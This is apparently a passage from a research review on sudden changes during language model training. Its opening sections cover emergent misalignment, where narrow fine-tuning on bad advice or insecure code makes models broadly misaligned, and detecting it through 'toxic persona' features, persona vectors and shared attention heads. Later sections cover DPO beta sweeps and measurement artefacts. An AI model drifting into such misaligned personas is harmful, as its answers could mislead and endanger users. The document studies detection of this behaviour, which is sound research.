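A steady relationship between loss and misalignment can still be compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's late onset, because a model's training loss can keep falling after it reaches its full score on a task, as it grows more confident. Misalignment could then keep increasing after the task appears to be finished. The two studies used different models and mostly different data, so this explanation remains to be tested.

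### Persona features as progress measures

Researchers can also track a feature inside the model instead of judging its answers. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, which is like a crosscoder but has a dictionary for a single model. Theirs had 2.1 million features and was trained on activations from the pretrained model behind GPT-4o. They looked for the features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then tested whether changing that activity changed the model's answers.

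The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding its direction to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activity reduced them. The feature also increased more in every misaligned model in the main comparison than in any aligned one. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many personas, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens one that makes such advice more likely.

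They then trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect data. When only 5% of the examples were incorrect, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and at 75% for code. As in the earlier gate example, an internal quantity changed well before the answers did.

These comparisons are between finished models trained on different shares of incorrect data, so they don't show that the feature rises before misalignment within a single run. The researchers also used their knowledge of which models were misaligned to choose the feature. However, when they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three "sarcastic persona" features were still among the 100 with the largest increases. A developer who inspected that list might notice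 the toxic persona without seeing any misaligned answers.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) reports that, besides changing the toxic persona, fine-tuning on bad advice weakens features linked to giving useful explanations and advice. Restoring the strongest of these features reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model. Suppressing such features in the original model usually caused little misalignment, so losing the assistant persona doesn't seem to be enough by itself to cause it.

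*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found the same pattern in four models besides GPT-4o. Fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass restrictions. Only 7–27% of features changed, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total shift.

A simpler method uses a persona vector. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, prompt it again to suppress the trait, and subtract the average internal activity in the second case from that in the first. They can then track a model during fine-tuning by calculating

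p(t) = (h(t) − h(0)) · v / |v|,

where v is the persona vector, h(t) is the model's average activity on a fixed set of prompts at step t, and h(0) is its activity before fine-tuning. A rising p(t) means that the activity is moving towards the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes evidence that persona vectors predict and control the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning. It argues that fine-tuning shifts activity along a direction that opens existing paths through the network.

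Emergent misalignment would then redirect mechanisms the model already had. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports that view, since vectors taken from very early pretraining checkpoints could still steer models after all their later training. An existing direction can take effect quickly, but p(t) can take any value between its starting and final levels, so the change can also be gradual.

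### Is there one switch for misalignment?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning made answers to some prompts more harmful than answers to others. They ran 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations through models before fine-tuning and measured how far the internal activity for each prompt was from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts tended to get the most harmful answers, with an average correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. If fine-tuning flipped a single switch between a good persona and an evil one, we might expect a more even effect across all kinds of questions.

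Li and colleagues argue that this contradicts the persona explanation. When they told four models to act evil instead of fine-tuning them, the average correlation was only −0.08, compared with −0.75 when the same four were fine-tuned. But the models differed widely. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the correlation was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning. The results are good evidence that misalignment spreads unevenly, but weaker evidence that personas play no part.

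They also found that there may be no single misalignment direction. In the Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (cosine −0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. A direction found in one experiment may therefore be a poor progress measure in another.

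Part of the difference comes from format. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by about half on average when the training examples were written as code.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components instead. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each copy, they found the direction in activation space that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones. They then inserted the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned copy into the original model and measured how far this shifted the original's activations along that direction.

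Out of 368 heads, the same three were among the top five in all three copies. To test whether the top five mattered, Haseeb and Tahir replaced their outputs with those of the original model while the fine-tuned copies wrote answers:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
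| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports recommendations | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly mattered for financial advice and sports. For medical advice, replacing them left most of the misalignment in place, and replacing random heads also had some effect. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one copy to another, they recovered on average 59–119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers.

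These results don't contradict Li and colleagues, because all three datasets consist of advice. They suggest that similar training data can redirect some of the same attention heads, but they don't show whether training on insecure code does so too. The final test had only nine questions. Haseeb and Tahir also examined finished models, so they couldn't tell whether the heads changed together at one point in training or gradually over the 337–397 steps.

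## Can stronger preference training tip a model from one state to another?

The studies of emergent misalignment mostly looked for sudden changes over training time. A sudden change that appears as a training setting is varied is closer to a phase transition in physics. Varma and colleagues looked for one in grokking by varying the dataset size. In preference training, the obvious setting to vary is a number called β (beta).

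### What β does

Each training example for direct preference optimisation (DPO) consists of a prompt, an answer that raters preferred and an answer that they rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from an older one. In the older method, developers train a reward model on such comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model (usually the model as it was before this stage). β is the weight on the penalty. DPO aims for the same optimum without a separate reward model, by minimising

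−log σ(βΔ), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and

Δ = log(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)).

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the reference model assigns to the same answer. Δ starts at zero and grows as the model shifts towards the preferred answer.

Suppose raters choose answer A over answer B three times out of four, and the reference model is equally likely to write either. The average loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) = 0.75, which means that βΔ = ln 3, or about 1.10. At two values of β, this gives:

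| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Δ at the lowest loss | 10.99 | 2.20 |
| Odds of A over B at that point | 59,049 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Steepness of the loss at the start | 0.025 | 0.125 |

A larger β therefore keeps the fully trained model closer to the reference model. But β also multiplies the gradient, so with plain gradient descent, a short run at a larger β can move the model further from the reference than an equally short run at a smaller β.

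This double role may be why papers disagree about the direction of β's effect. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes a larger β as giving stronger updates and a smaller one as anchoring the model more tightly. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the penalty a weight of 1/β, so in that paper a larger β does weaken the penalty.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured the combined effect in a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model. At a fixed learning rate, the smallest β left the model close to the reference. The final KL divergence was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. Kruzhilov explains this by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops once the slope of the loss falls below some tolerance τ. Then Δ ends at

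(1/β) ln(β/τ − 1)

if β is above 2τ, and at zero otherwise. With τ = 0.0006, close to the fitted value, Δ ends at 0 for β = 0.0012, 464 for β = 0.0028, 275 for β = 0.01 and 51 for β = 0.1. A model can thus change most at an intermediate β without having a second state to fall into. These runs used plain SGD. The more common optimiser AdamW rescales the gradients, which partly hides the effect.

### A sweep of β in three models

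Pollanen (2026) trained Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B with DPO at 13 values of β, from 0.0005 to 0.1, in *The Viscosity of Logic*. Each run started from a fresh copy of the pretrained model and lasted 200 steps of four preference pairs each, using AdamW and a rank-8 LoRA adapter. Pollanen then tested the models on 14 short probes: three on logic, three on arithmetic, four on output format, two on resisting false claims and two on negation. The score is the log-probability of a right answer minus that of a wrong one, adjusted for length, so a positive score means the model favours the right answer.

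In Mistral-7B, the average logic score was positive only in a narrow band:

| β | Average logic score | Preference margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.65 | 3.1 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | 6.7 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | 7.3 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | 5.0 |
| 0.010 | +0.04 | 5.3 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 | 4.5 |
| 0.015 | −0.04 | 4.5 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 | 5.0 |
| 0.050 | −0.44 | 6.9 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | 8.3 |

DPO trains the model to favour the preferred answers over the rejected ones, and the preference margin measures how strongly it does so. A developer who chose the run with the highest margin would pick β = 0.1, well outside the band.

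Pollanen calls a larger β "higher alignment pressure", but in Rafailov and colleagues' derivation a larger β keeps the model closer to the starting model. Either description could fit runs of only 200 steps. Each run's KL divergence from the starting model would show which one does, but Pollanen reports the margin instead.

The other two models had no such band. Qwen's scores changed smoothly with β. LLaMA's logic score stayed negative, even when Pollanen varied the learning rate twentyfold at three values of β. Across LLaMA's 13 runs, the correlation between preference margin and logic score was −0.91, compared with +0.27 in Mistral. The LLaMA runs that looked best by DPO's own measure therefore tended to be worst at logic, which is a good reason not to choose a model by its margin alone. However, the correlation doesn't show how much the logic score changed, and Pollanen describes LLaMA's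 logic profile as flat.

### How sharp is the band?

The scores in the table come from one seed. When Pollanen trained Mistral with five seeds at β = 0.006, the logic score had a variance of 0.016, or a standard deviation of about 0.13, compared with about 0.02 for LLaMA. Pollanen treats Mistral's larger spread as a sign of a nearby boundary, because fluctuations in physical systems also grow near a critical point.

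The spread also makes the boundary hard to locate. Between β = 0.008 and β = 0.020, the scores range only from −0.06 to +0.16, so the choice of seed alone could explain the changes of sign. Five runs at β = 0.01 in another of Pollanen's experiments averaged +0.29, compared with +0.04 for the single run in the sweep. The broader rise from −0.65 to around zero and the later fall to −0.44 are several times larger than the spread, so they are less likely to be noise.

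The individual logic probes don't show a band. Mistral always favoured the right answer to one syllogism, did so for the other only at β = 0.001, and never did so for a problem about ordering. It therefore got one probe out of three right inside the band and at every β outside it except 0.001, where it got two right but had its lowest average score. The average became positive because the sizes of the preferences changed, without any wrong answer becoming right.

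A separate set of association probes somewhat supports the claim of a sharp change. Mistral's score on them rose by 175% between β = 0.009 and β = 0.010, though this result also comes from only one seed.

Pollanen uses "phase transition" operationally, to mean a qualitative change over a narrow range of β, with outcomes that depend on the path taken and, near the boundary, on the seed. The paper makes no claim about critical exponents or mechanisms, and its probes couldn't identify a mechanism because they measure only behaviour.

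### Does the route matter?

To test for hysteresis, Pollanen trained Mistral to the same final β by two routes, with five seeds each. One route was 200 steps at β = 0.01, and the other was 200 steps at β = 0.02 followed by 200 steps at β = 0.01.

| Probes | Direct route | Detour | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

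For logic, a test based on ranks gave p = 0.0625, the lowest value it can give with five pairs of runs.

The detour left the model worse on all three measures, but it also doubled the amount of training. Longer training on a narrow dataset can erode other skills through ordinary forgetting, whatever the value of β. Several further runs would help to separate these explanations:

- 400 steps at β = 0.01 would show whether longer training alone lowers the scores.
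- 200 steps at a lower β, such as 0.005, followed by 200 at β = 0.01 would show whether the harm depends on passing through a higher β.
- 200 steps on unrelated text, followed by 200 at β = 0.01, would show how much comes from general forgetting.
- A much longer final stage would show whether the gap lasts or the model simply needed more time to settle.

Pollanen reports none of these, so the experiment shows that training history matters but not that Mistral has two stable states at β = 0.01.

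### Lowering β as cooling

The optimum that Rafailov and colleagues derived has the same form as a physical system in equilibrium:

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. β acts as the temperature and the reward as negative energy, so lowering β is like cooling the model.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) points out that this smooth formula can produce changes that look sudden. Suppose the reference model gives a rare answer with probability 0.1% and a common one the rest of the time, and the rare answer's reward is higher by 1. The rare answer's probability at the optimum is 5% at β = 0.25, 50% at about β = 0.145 and 96% at β = 0.1. The model's usual answer changes, but the probabilities of the two answers shift continuously as β falls. Li and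 Liu therefore do not assume that every jump in performance is a phase transition.

Each β has only one such optimum. If training always reached it, the route would not matter and there would be no hysteresis. Path dependence must therefore come from how training moves the weights or from a change of reference model along the way.

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (Song and Zhu, 2026) shows that the values of 1/β add up when each stage uses the previous stage's model as its reference and reaches its optimum. If the second stage of Pollanen's detour used the first stage's model as its reference, its ideal result would match a single run at β = 1/(50 + 100), or about 0.0067. The two routes would then lead to different settings, so comparing them would not test hysteresis. *GIFT* (2026) uses the same additivity deliberately, to divide one total amount of "cooling" between supervised fine-tuning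 and reinforcement learning.

Song and Zhu also tested the thermodynamic description directly. They trained Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning to choose the next step in two simplified tasks, one with eight safety tests and one with 12 checkpoints in a physics problem. After each of eight rounds, they sampled 4,096 choices from every step to estimate how often the model moved from one step to another. Without using the rewards, they then assigned each step a "height" so that the model tended to move downhill. Their order parameter is the correlation between the differences in height between steps and the model's preference for moving in one direction over the other.

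The order parameter rose as β fell, following the smooth curve that the theory predicts. In the safety task, runs with seven other penalty weights lay close to the same curve without refitting. When Song and Zhu made the reward depend mainly on the particular move instead of its destination, the model still earned more reward, but the final order parameter fell from 0.78 to 0.46. The measure therefore tracks something other than success at the task. However, the fit relies on an adjusted β, about three times the nominal value, because training stopped short of the optimum. The researchers also chose the possible steps in advance, and doing this for open-ended behaviour would be much harder.

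Equilibrium theory can't describe the path that training takes to the optimum. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) uses ideas from non-equilibrium chemistry instead. It predicts that behaviour changes after the size of the gradient peaks, with a delay given by a set formula. This is testable, but the paper treats phase transitions in alignment fine-tuning as established, partly based on the rank-1 adapter experiments that Rao and colleagues questioned.

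### History without separate states

Training history can also matter when a model changes smoothly. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) fine-tuned models towards a behaviour such as safe answers, then in the opposite direction, then back towards the original behaviour. They began the last stage from checkpoints with matched scores, close to the starting level. Models that had trained for longer in the first stage still relearned the behaviour faster. The pattern appeared for safety, emergent misalignment and the tone of film reviews, with three seeds.

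Huang and colleagues explain this with an equation for small, smooth updates. Early training changes which tokens the model uses when it gives a safe answer, and some of that change remains after safe answers become rare again. The score measures only how often answers are safe, so it does not show this remaining change. They did not measure the change directly, but their explanation does not require a barrier or second phase. Pollanen's result could have a similar cause.

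### Crystallisation

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, compare post-training to a liquid freezing around a seed crystal. They asked two model families, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, to make random choices in 15 tasks, such as picking a digit or rolling a die. For each task, they started the model's reply in 100 ways, from "drum roll" to formal phrases, and collected 2,000 valid answers for each.

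In the pretrained models, the distribution of answers depended heavily on the opening. After supervised fine-tuning, nearly all the openings gave the same distribution, which closely resembled the pretrained model's distribution for one of the openings. Samanta and colleagues call this the seed. DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly concentrated probability on the seed's most common answers. The main exception was choosing a number from 1 to 500.

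Preference training thus sharpened a pattern that supervised fine-tuning had already set, which is closer to gradual cooling than to a change of state. The analogy with a seed crystal is looser, because Samanta and colleagues identified each seed afterwards by picking whichever of the 100 original distributions was closest to the fine-tuned model's, so some resemblance was likely. An equivalent of supercooling would be better evidence of a barrier between two states, but they leave the search for one to future work. They also had only four checkpoints per model, one for the pretrained model and one after each stage of post-training, so the collapse onto one distribution could have taken a few steps or all of supervised fine-tuning.

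## When is a jump created, or hidden, by the way it is measured?

Widely spaced checkpoints, like those of Samanta and colleagues, can make a smooth change look like a jump. Scoring rules, the softmax and the axes of a plot can do the same. Averaging can turn many real jumps into one smooth curve.

### Answers that must be entirely right

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) examines reports of "emergent abilities", skills that small language models lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. Its argument is about model size, but the same arithmetic applies to training steps.

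Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. A test that requires an exact match gives the model a point with probability p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as the model improves, but the exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the early progress even harder to see. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5, for example, has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

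Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size, while the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. When they added test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities an earlier researcher had listed. One was exact match, and the other gives a point if the model's most probable multiple-choice option is correct. The jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored one model family's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

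Researchers have also created a jump on purpose. Networks that compress and reconstruct small images improved smoothly as the networks got larger. But when the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

Grokking can arise in the same way, as Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, showed with a network that has a single layer of weights and no nonlinear step. It learns to copy another such network. Its answers are ordinary numbers, so "correct" has to mean that the squared error is below some tolerance ε. If the test loss is L, the test accuracy is

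erf(√(ε/2L)),

where erf is a standard S-shaped function. As the loss falls tenfold at a time from 1,000ε to 0.1ε, accuracy goes from 3% to 8%, 25%, 68% and 99.8%. Late in training, the test loss is a fixed multiple of the training loss, so it drops below the tolerance later. That produces the delay, although the network never switches from one strategy to another. In the words of Levi and colleagues, "nothing particularly interesting is happening at this threshold".

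In modular addition, however, the test loss itself stays high for thousands of epochs before it drops, which a threshold on accuracy can't explain.

### Jumps in continuous measures

Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have abilities that appear abruptly, and several replies argue that some do. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point in training.

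These results rule out exact match as the cause, but a continuous measure can still change sharply when the quantity beneath it changes smoothly. Probabilities and Brier scores, for example, are both computed from the softmax, which can turn a gradual change in the logits into a steep one. Several measures can also change sharply together because they all depend on one quantity that is changing fastest at that point, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

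Researchers also dispute how to count jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues' survey of BIG-Bench used a score that divides the total improvement by the typical improvement between neighbouring model sizes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that four models with accuracies of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score 85/10 = 8.5, which is below the cut-off. An even climb from 5% to 90% would score 3. Whether an ability counts as emergent therefore also depends on where the cut-off is set. The 92% figure doesn't have this problem, because it comes from a list made by hand.

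Measurements inside the model answer the objection better. The attention patterns behind induction heads and BERT's grammar also changed sharply, and measuring them doesn't involve the readout. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends looking for a mechanism and checking whether a claimed jump still appears when the metric, the prompt or the subset of data changes.

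### Judges with a cut-off

Studies of misalignment usually have a language model grade each answer, and some then count the answers that fall on the wrong side of a cut-off. Suppose a judge grades alignment from 0 to 100, answers below 30 count as misaligned, and the grades follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. As the average grade falls from 80 to 50, the share of misaligned answers rises from almost nothing to 2%, and as the average falls another 30 points, to 20, the share rises to 84%.

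The cut-off matters much less if the grades fall into two widely separated groups. If every answer gets either 90 or 10, the average depends only on the share below 30, so both jump together. A histogram of the grades at each checkpoint would show whether they are split this way.

Schreiber and Goldstein avoided a cut-off of this kind by comparing average grades, but they introduced another threshold by using statistical significance to date the onset. Judges can also have their own thresholds, though Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study that measured whether human judgements do. Grades can also shift for reasons unrelated to alignment, such as answer length, which confounded Rao and colleagues' first results.

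### Near-synonyms and the softmax

Even without a scoring rule, the model's last step changes the shape of the curve. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Prakash and Dontabhaktuni, 2026) fine-tuned five small language models, with 70 to 410 million weights, on ten sentences whose correct last word has a close synonym. In "She watched thirty years of hard work reduced to", for example, "ashes" has to be more probable than "rubble".

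Their order parameter is the correct word's score minus the synonym's, so it is positive when the correct word scores higher. A word's score is the sum of the model's probabilities for all the likely tokens, each weighted by the square of the cosine between that token's embedding and the word's. For "longing" and "yearning" the cosine is about 0.85, so 72% of any probability the model gives to "longing" also counts towards "yearning".

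When Prakash and Dontabhaktuni fine-tuned all the weights of SmolLM-360M, the order parameter jumped for most sentences. For "longing", it hardly moved for nine steps, and then the word's probability rose from about 0.5 to about 0.95 in one step. They conclude that the jump comes from the softmax and that nothing inside the model changed abruptly.

To see how the softmax could do this, suppose the exponentials of all the other logits add up to 100 and the correct token has logit z. Its probability is

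p = e^z / (e^z + 100).

| z | 0 | 2 | 4.6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

If z rises at a steady rate, p stays close to zero for a while, then climbs and levels off. Someone who plotted only p might think the model had found a new solution around z = 4.6.

This explains a plateau followed by a climb, but not a climb that takes one step. The curve's slope is never more than 1/4, and z has to rise by about 2.9 for p to go from 0.5 to 0.95. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni report that the gap between the logits of "longing" and "yearning" grew by only 0.009 in the step with the jump. However, they calculated that gap from embeddings rescaled to length 1, which don't give the model's true logits. If the reported probabilities are right, the true logit of "longing" must have risen in that one step by about 2.9 relative to all the other tokens combined.

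One published value is also impossible under the paper's own definition. The order parameter for "longing" reportedly reached +0.95, but it can't exceed about 0.53 when the cosine is 0.85.

A large learning rate could produce a big step in the logits. In SmolLM-360M, the sentence ending in "purpose" changed gradually at a learning rate of 0.00002 and jumped at 0.00003. This fits a smooth process sampled in large steps better than it fits a new state, but it doesn't prove that the process was smooth.

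### What freezing the embeddings rules out

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni also considered whether the embeddings themselves might reorganise, as the atoms in a magnet do when they line up. They repeated the runs with LoRA applied only to the attention layers, which leaves every embedding fixed. The number of sentences that jumped, out of ten, was:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 9 | 0 |
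| GPT-2-medium | 10 | 0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 | 10 |

Several sentences also jumped in Pythia-70M under LoRA, where the embeddings stayed fixed, so jumps don't require the embeddings to move. Full fine-tuning also supports this, since the overlaps between embeddings changed by less than 0.0002 over 50 steps.

The jumps vanished in SmolLM-360M and GPT-2-medium, perhaps because LoRA makes smaller changes. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni estimate that SmolLM-360M needs a learning rate about 35 times higher with LoRA before the correct word overtakes its synonym. They have not explained the result for LLaMA-3.2-1B. They first suspected that this model had a separate output matrix that was still changing, but found that it uses the frozen embeddings for its output. They haven't tested other possible explanations, such as the way the model encodes word positions.

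Even with every embedding frozen, LoRA changes the attention layers, and through them the hidden state that feeds into the softmax. If a circuit in those layers switched on abruptly, the logits would still jump. The control therefore rules out changes to the embeddings as the cause of a jump, but not changes to circuits, which are the subject of most of the research on mechanisms.

One apparent jump came purely from the measurement. The order parameter covers only the smallest set of tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, and this set can change from step to step. Under LoRA, the curve for the sentence ending in "shock" seemed to jump, but it was smooth when the researchers kept the set fixed.

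They also predicted the learning rate at which the correct words would overtake their synonyms in a sixth model, GPT-Neo-125M, before running it. The prediction was within 2.1% of the measured value. But it used an average over three similar models, and predictions from each model alone would have ranged from 41% too low to 85% too high, so some of the accuracy may be luck.

### Axes, checkpoints and schedules

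Power and colleagues' best-known plot of grokking has a logarithmic time axis, which compresses late changes. On such an axis from step 1 to step 1,000,000, a rise from step 400,000 to the end takes up 60% of the run but only 7% of the width. A linear axis compresses early changes instead, so a rise from step 1,000 to step 10,000 takes up less than 1% of its width, compared with 17% on the logarithmic axis.

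*Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024) fits the same S-shaped function to a run's training and test accuracy. Researchers can then calculate, rather than judge by eye, how steep the late rise in test accuracy is compared with the early rise in training accuracy, whichever axis they use.

Any change that starts and finishes between two checkpoints looks like a jump, and so does one that happens between two of the model sizes being compared. Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, so a large but smooth improvement between those two could look sudden.

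Changes in the learning rate can also bend a curve. Many runs begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises linearly from zero. If some internal quantity moves at a speed proportional to the learning rate, halfway through the warm-up it has covered only a quarter of the distance it will cover by the end of the warm-up. It seems to accelerate, but only because the learning rate is rising. A tenfold cut later in the run makes the curve level off suddenly. Plotting the quantity against the running total of the learning rate, instead of the step number, removes both bends.

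The learning rate also affects whether an internal change seems to come before a change in behaviour. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) tracked a measure of curvature that rises before networks grok arithmetic modulo 97. The rise came with 95% of the steps before grokking still remaining at a learning rate of 0.00003, but with only 24% remaining at 0.003. With widely spaced checkpoints, the rise and grokking would look simultaneous at the higher rate and clearly separate at the lower one.

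A change in the data can force a change in the model at a particular step. This happens when training switches from one dataset to another or, by accident, when a file is sorted by topic and never shuffled. Researchers can test for this by shuffling the data differently or moving the switch to another step. If the jump moves too, the data determined its timing. The model may still have changed its mechanism at that point, but the experiment then provides little evidence about whether it would have done so abruptly without the change in data.

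### Many small steps in a smooth curve

All these artefacts exaggerate a change or make it seem more sudden, whereas averages make it look smaller or more gradual. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a language model's skill consists of a huge number of separate pieces, called quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not. In their account, some quanta are useful far more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.

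Suppose the k-th most useful piece matters for a share of the data proportional to k^−(α+1), and that learning a piece lowers the loss by the same amount on every example that needs it. Once the model has learned n pieces, the loss still to be removed is the sum of the shares of all the later ones, which is roughly proportional to

n^−α.

With α = 0.4, learning the hundredth piece removes only about 0.4% of the remaining loss. That step is too small to see in a plot of the total loss, which follows a smooth power law.

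Michaud and colleagues built a task that works this way. It has 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Each is a version of the sparse parity problem with its own three positions to find. As a small network trained, the loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss declined smoothly.

The steps are less clear in real language models. Michaud and colleagues followed individual tokens across models of different sizes in the Pythia family. For some tokens the loss fell at one particular size, but for most it fell at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on several skills. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any gradual curve could be the sum of unseen steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the theory to derive how loss depends jointly on model size and the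 amount of distinct data. A good fit would support the power law, which other theories can also produce, but would be little evidence for the steps.

### Looking for the steps

If one example needs several skills, even that example's loss curve combines their effects. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) presents POLCA, a method that tries to separate the skills by splitting each example's loss according to the direction in which the weights moved.

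1. At intervals during training, the researchers find the directions in weight space along which the loss curves most strongly, and collect them into a list.
2. Between checkpoints, they credit part of the change in an example's loss to each direction b. To a first approximation, that part is (g·b)(d·b), where g is the gradient of the example's loss and d is the movement of the weights. The full method adds a correction for curvature.
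3. They add up these parts over time, which gives every example a separate curve for each direction, and then group examples with similar curves.

In a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer but not the cases in which the model has to carry a 1. In the best group, 51% of the examples involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best group found with POLCA. In a model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA's groups matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

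This is good evidence that the method finds skills that ordinary loss curves hide. Part of the gap between 51% and 97% may come from selection, since POLCA produces groups for many directions and its figure is for the best one. The evidence that those skills arrive abruptly is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a "breakthrough" to the point where a curve accelerates most, which has the same weakness as the dating of changes in BERT. In 36% of POLCA's groups, the breakthrough came after the overall loss had levelled off, which shows that learning was late but not necessarily sudden. The curves for single directions can also partly cancel out. Along one direction in the Wikipedia model, the loss rose for one kind of noun phrase as it fell for another.

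So far POLCA has worked only on small models. It needs closely spaced checkpoints and compute-intensive curvature calculations, and published fine-tuning runs rarely include even the checkpoints.

### Averaging over seeds

Averaging several runs can hide a jump that occurs in every one of them. Suppose ten runs each go from 0% to 100% accuracy in a single step, the first at step 100, the second at step 200, and so on up to step 1,000. The average rises by ten points every hundred steps, which looks like steady progress over the whole period. Plotting the runs separately, or aligning them at their jumps before averaging, would show the jump.

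The way results are summarized across seeds can also create or hide a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 copies of a small transformer from different random seeds at each of several sizes. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40 digits. At many sizes the copies fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The probability of ending up in the successful group rose gradually with model size. Average accuracy also rose fairly smoothly, but the most common result jumped from low to high at one size.

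Most studies train one model per size. At each size, the single result comes from one group or the other, so the study may show a jump at almost any size in the range, or several jumps, or none. Zhao and colleagues could pick some seeds whose curves looked abrupt and others whose curves looked nearly straight.

The two groups remained when accuracy was replaced with a continuous measure based on the loss of the worst token in each answer. A measure that varies smoothly with the loss has no threshold that could split one group into two, so this result answers Schaeffer and colleagues' objection more directly than a bend in a single curve does.

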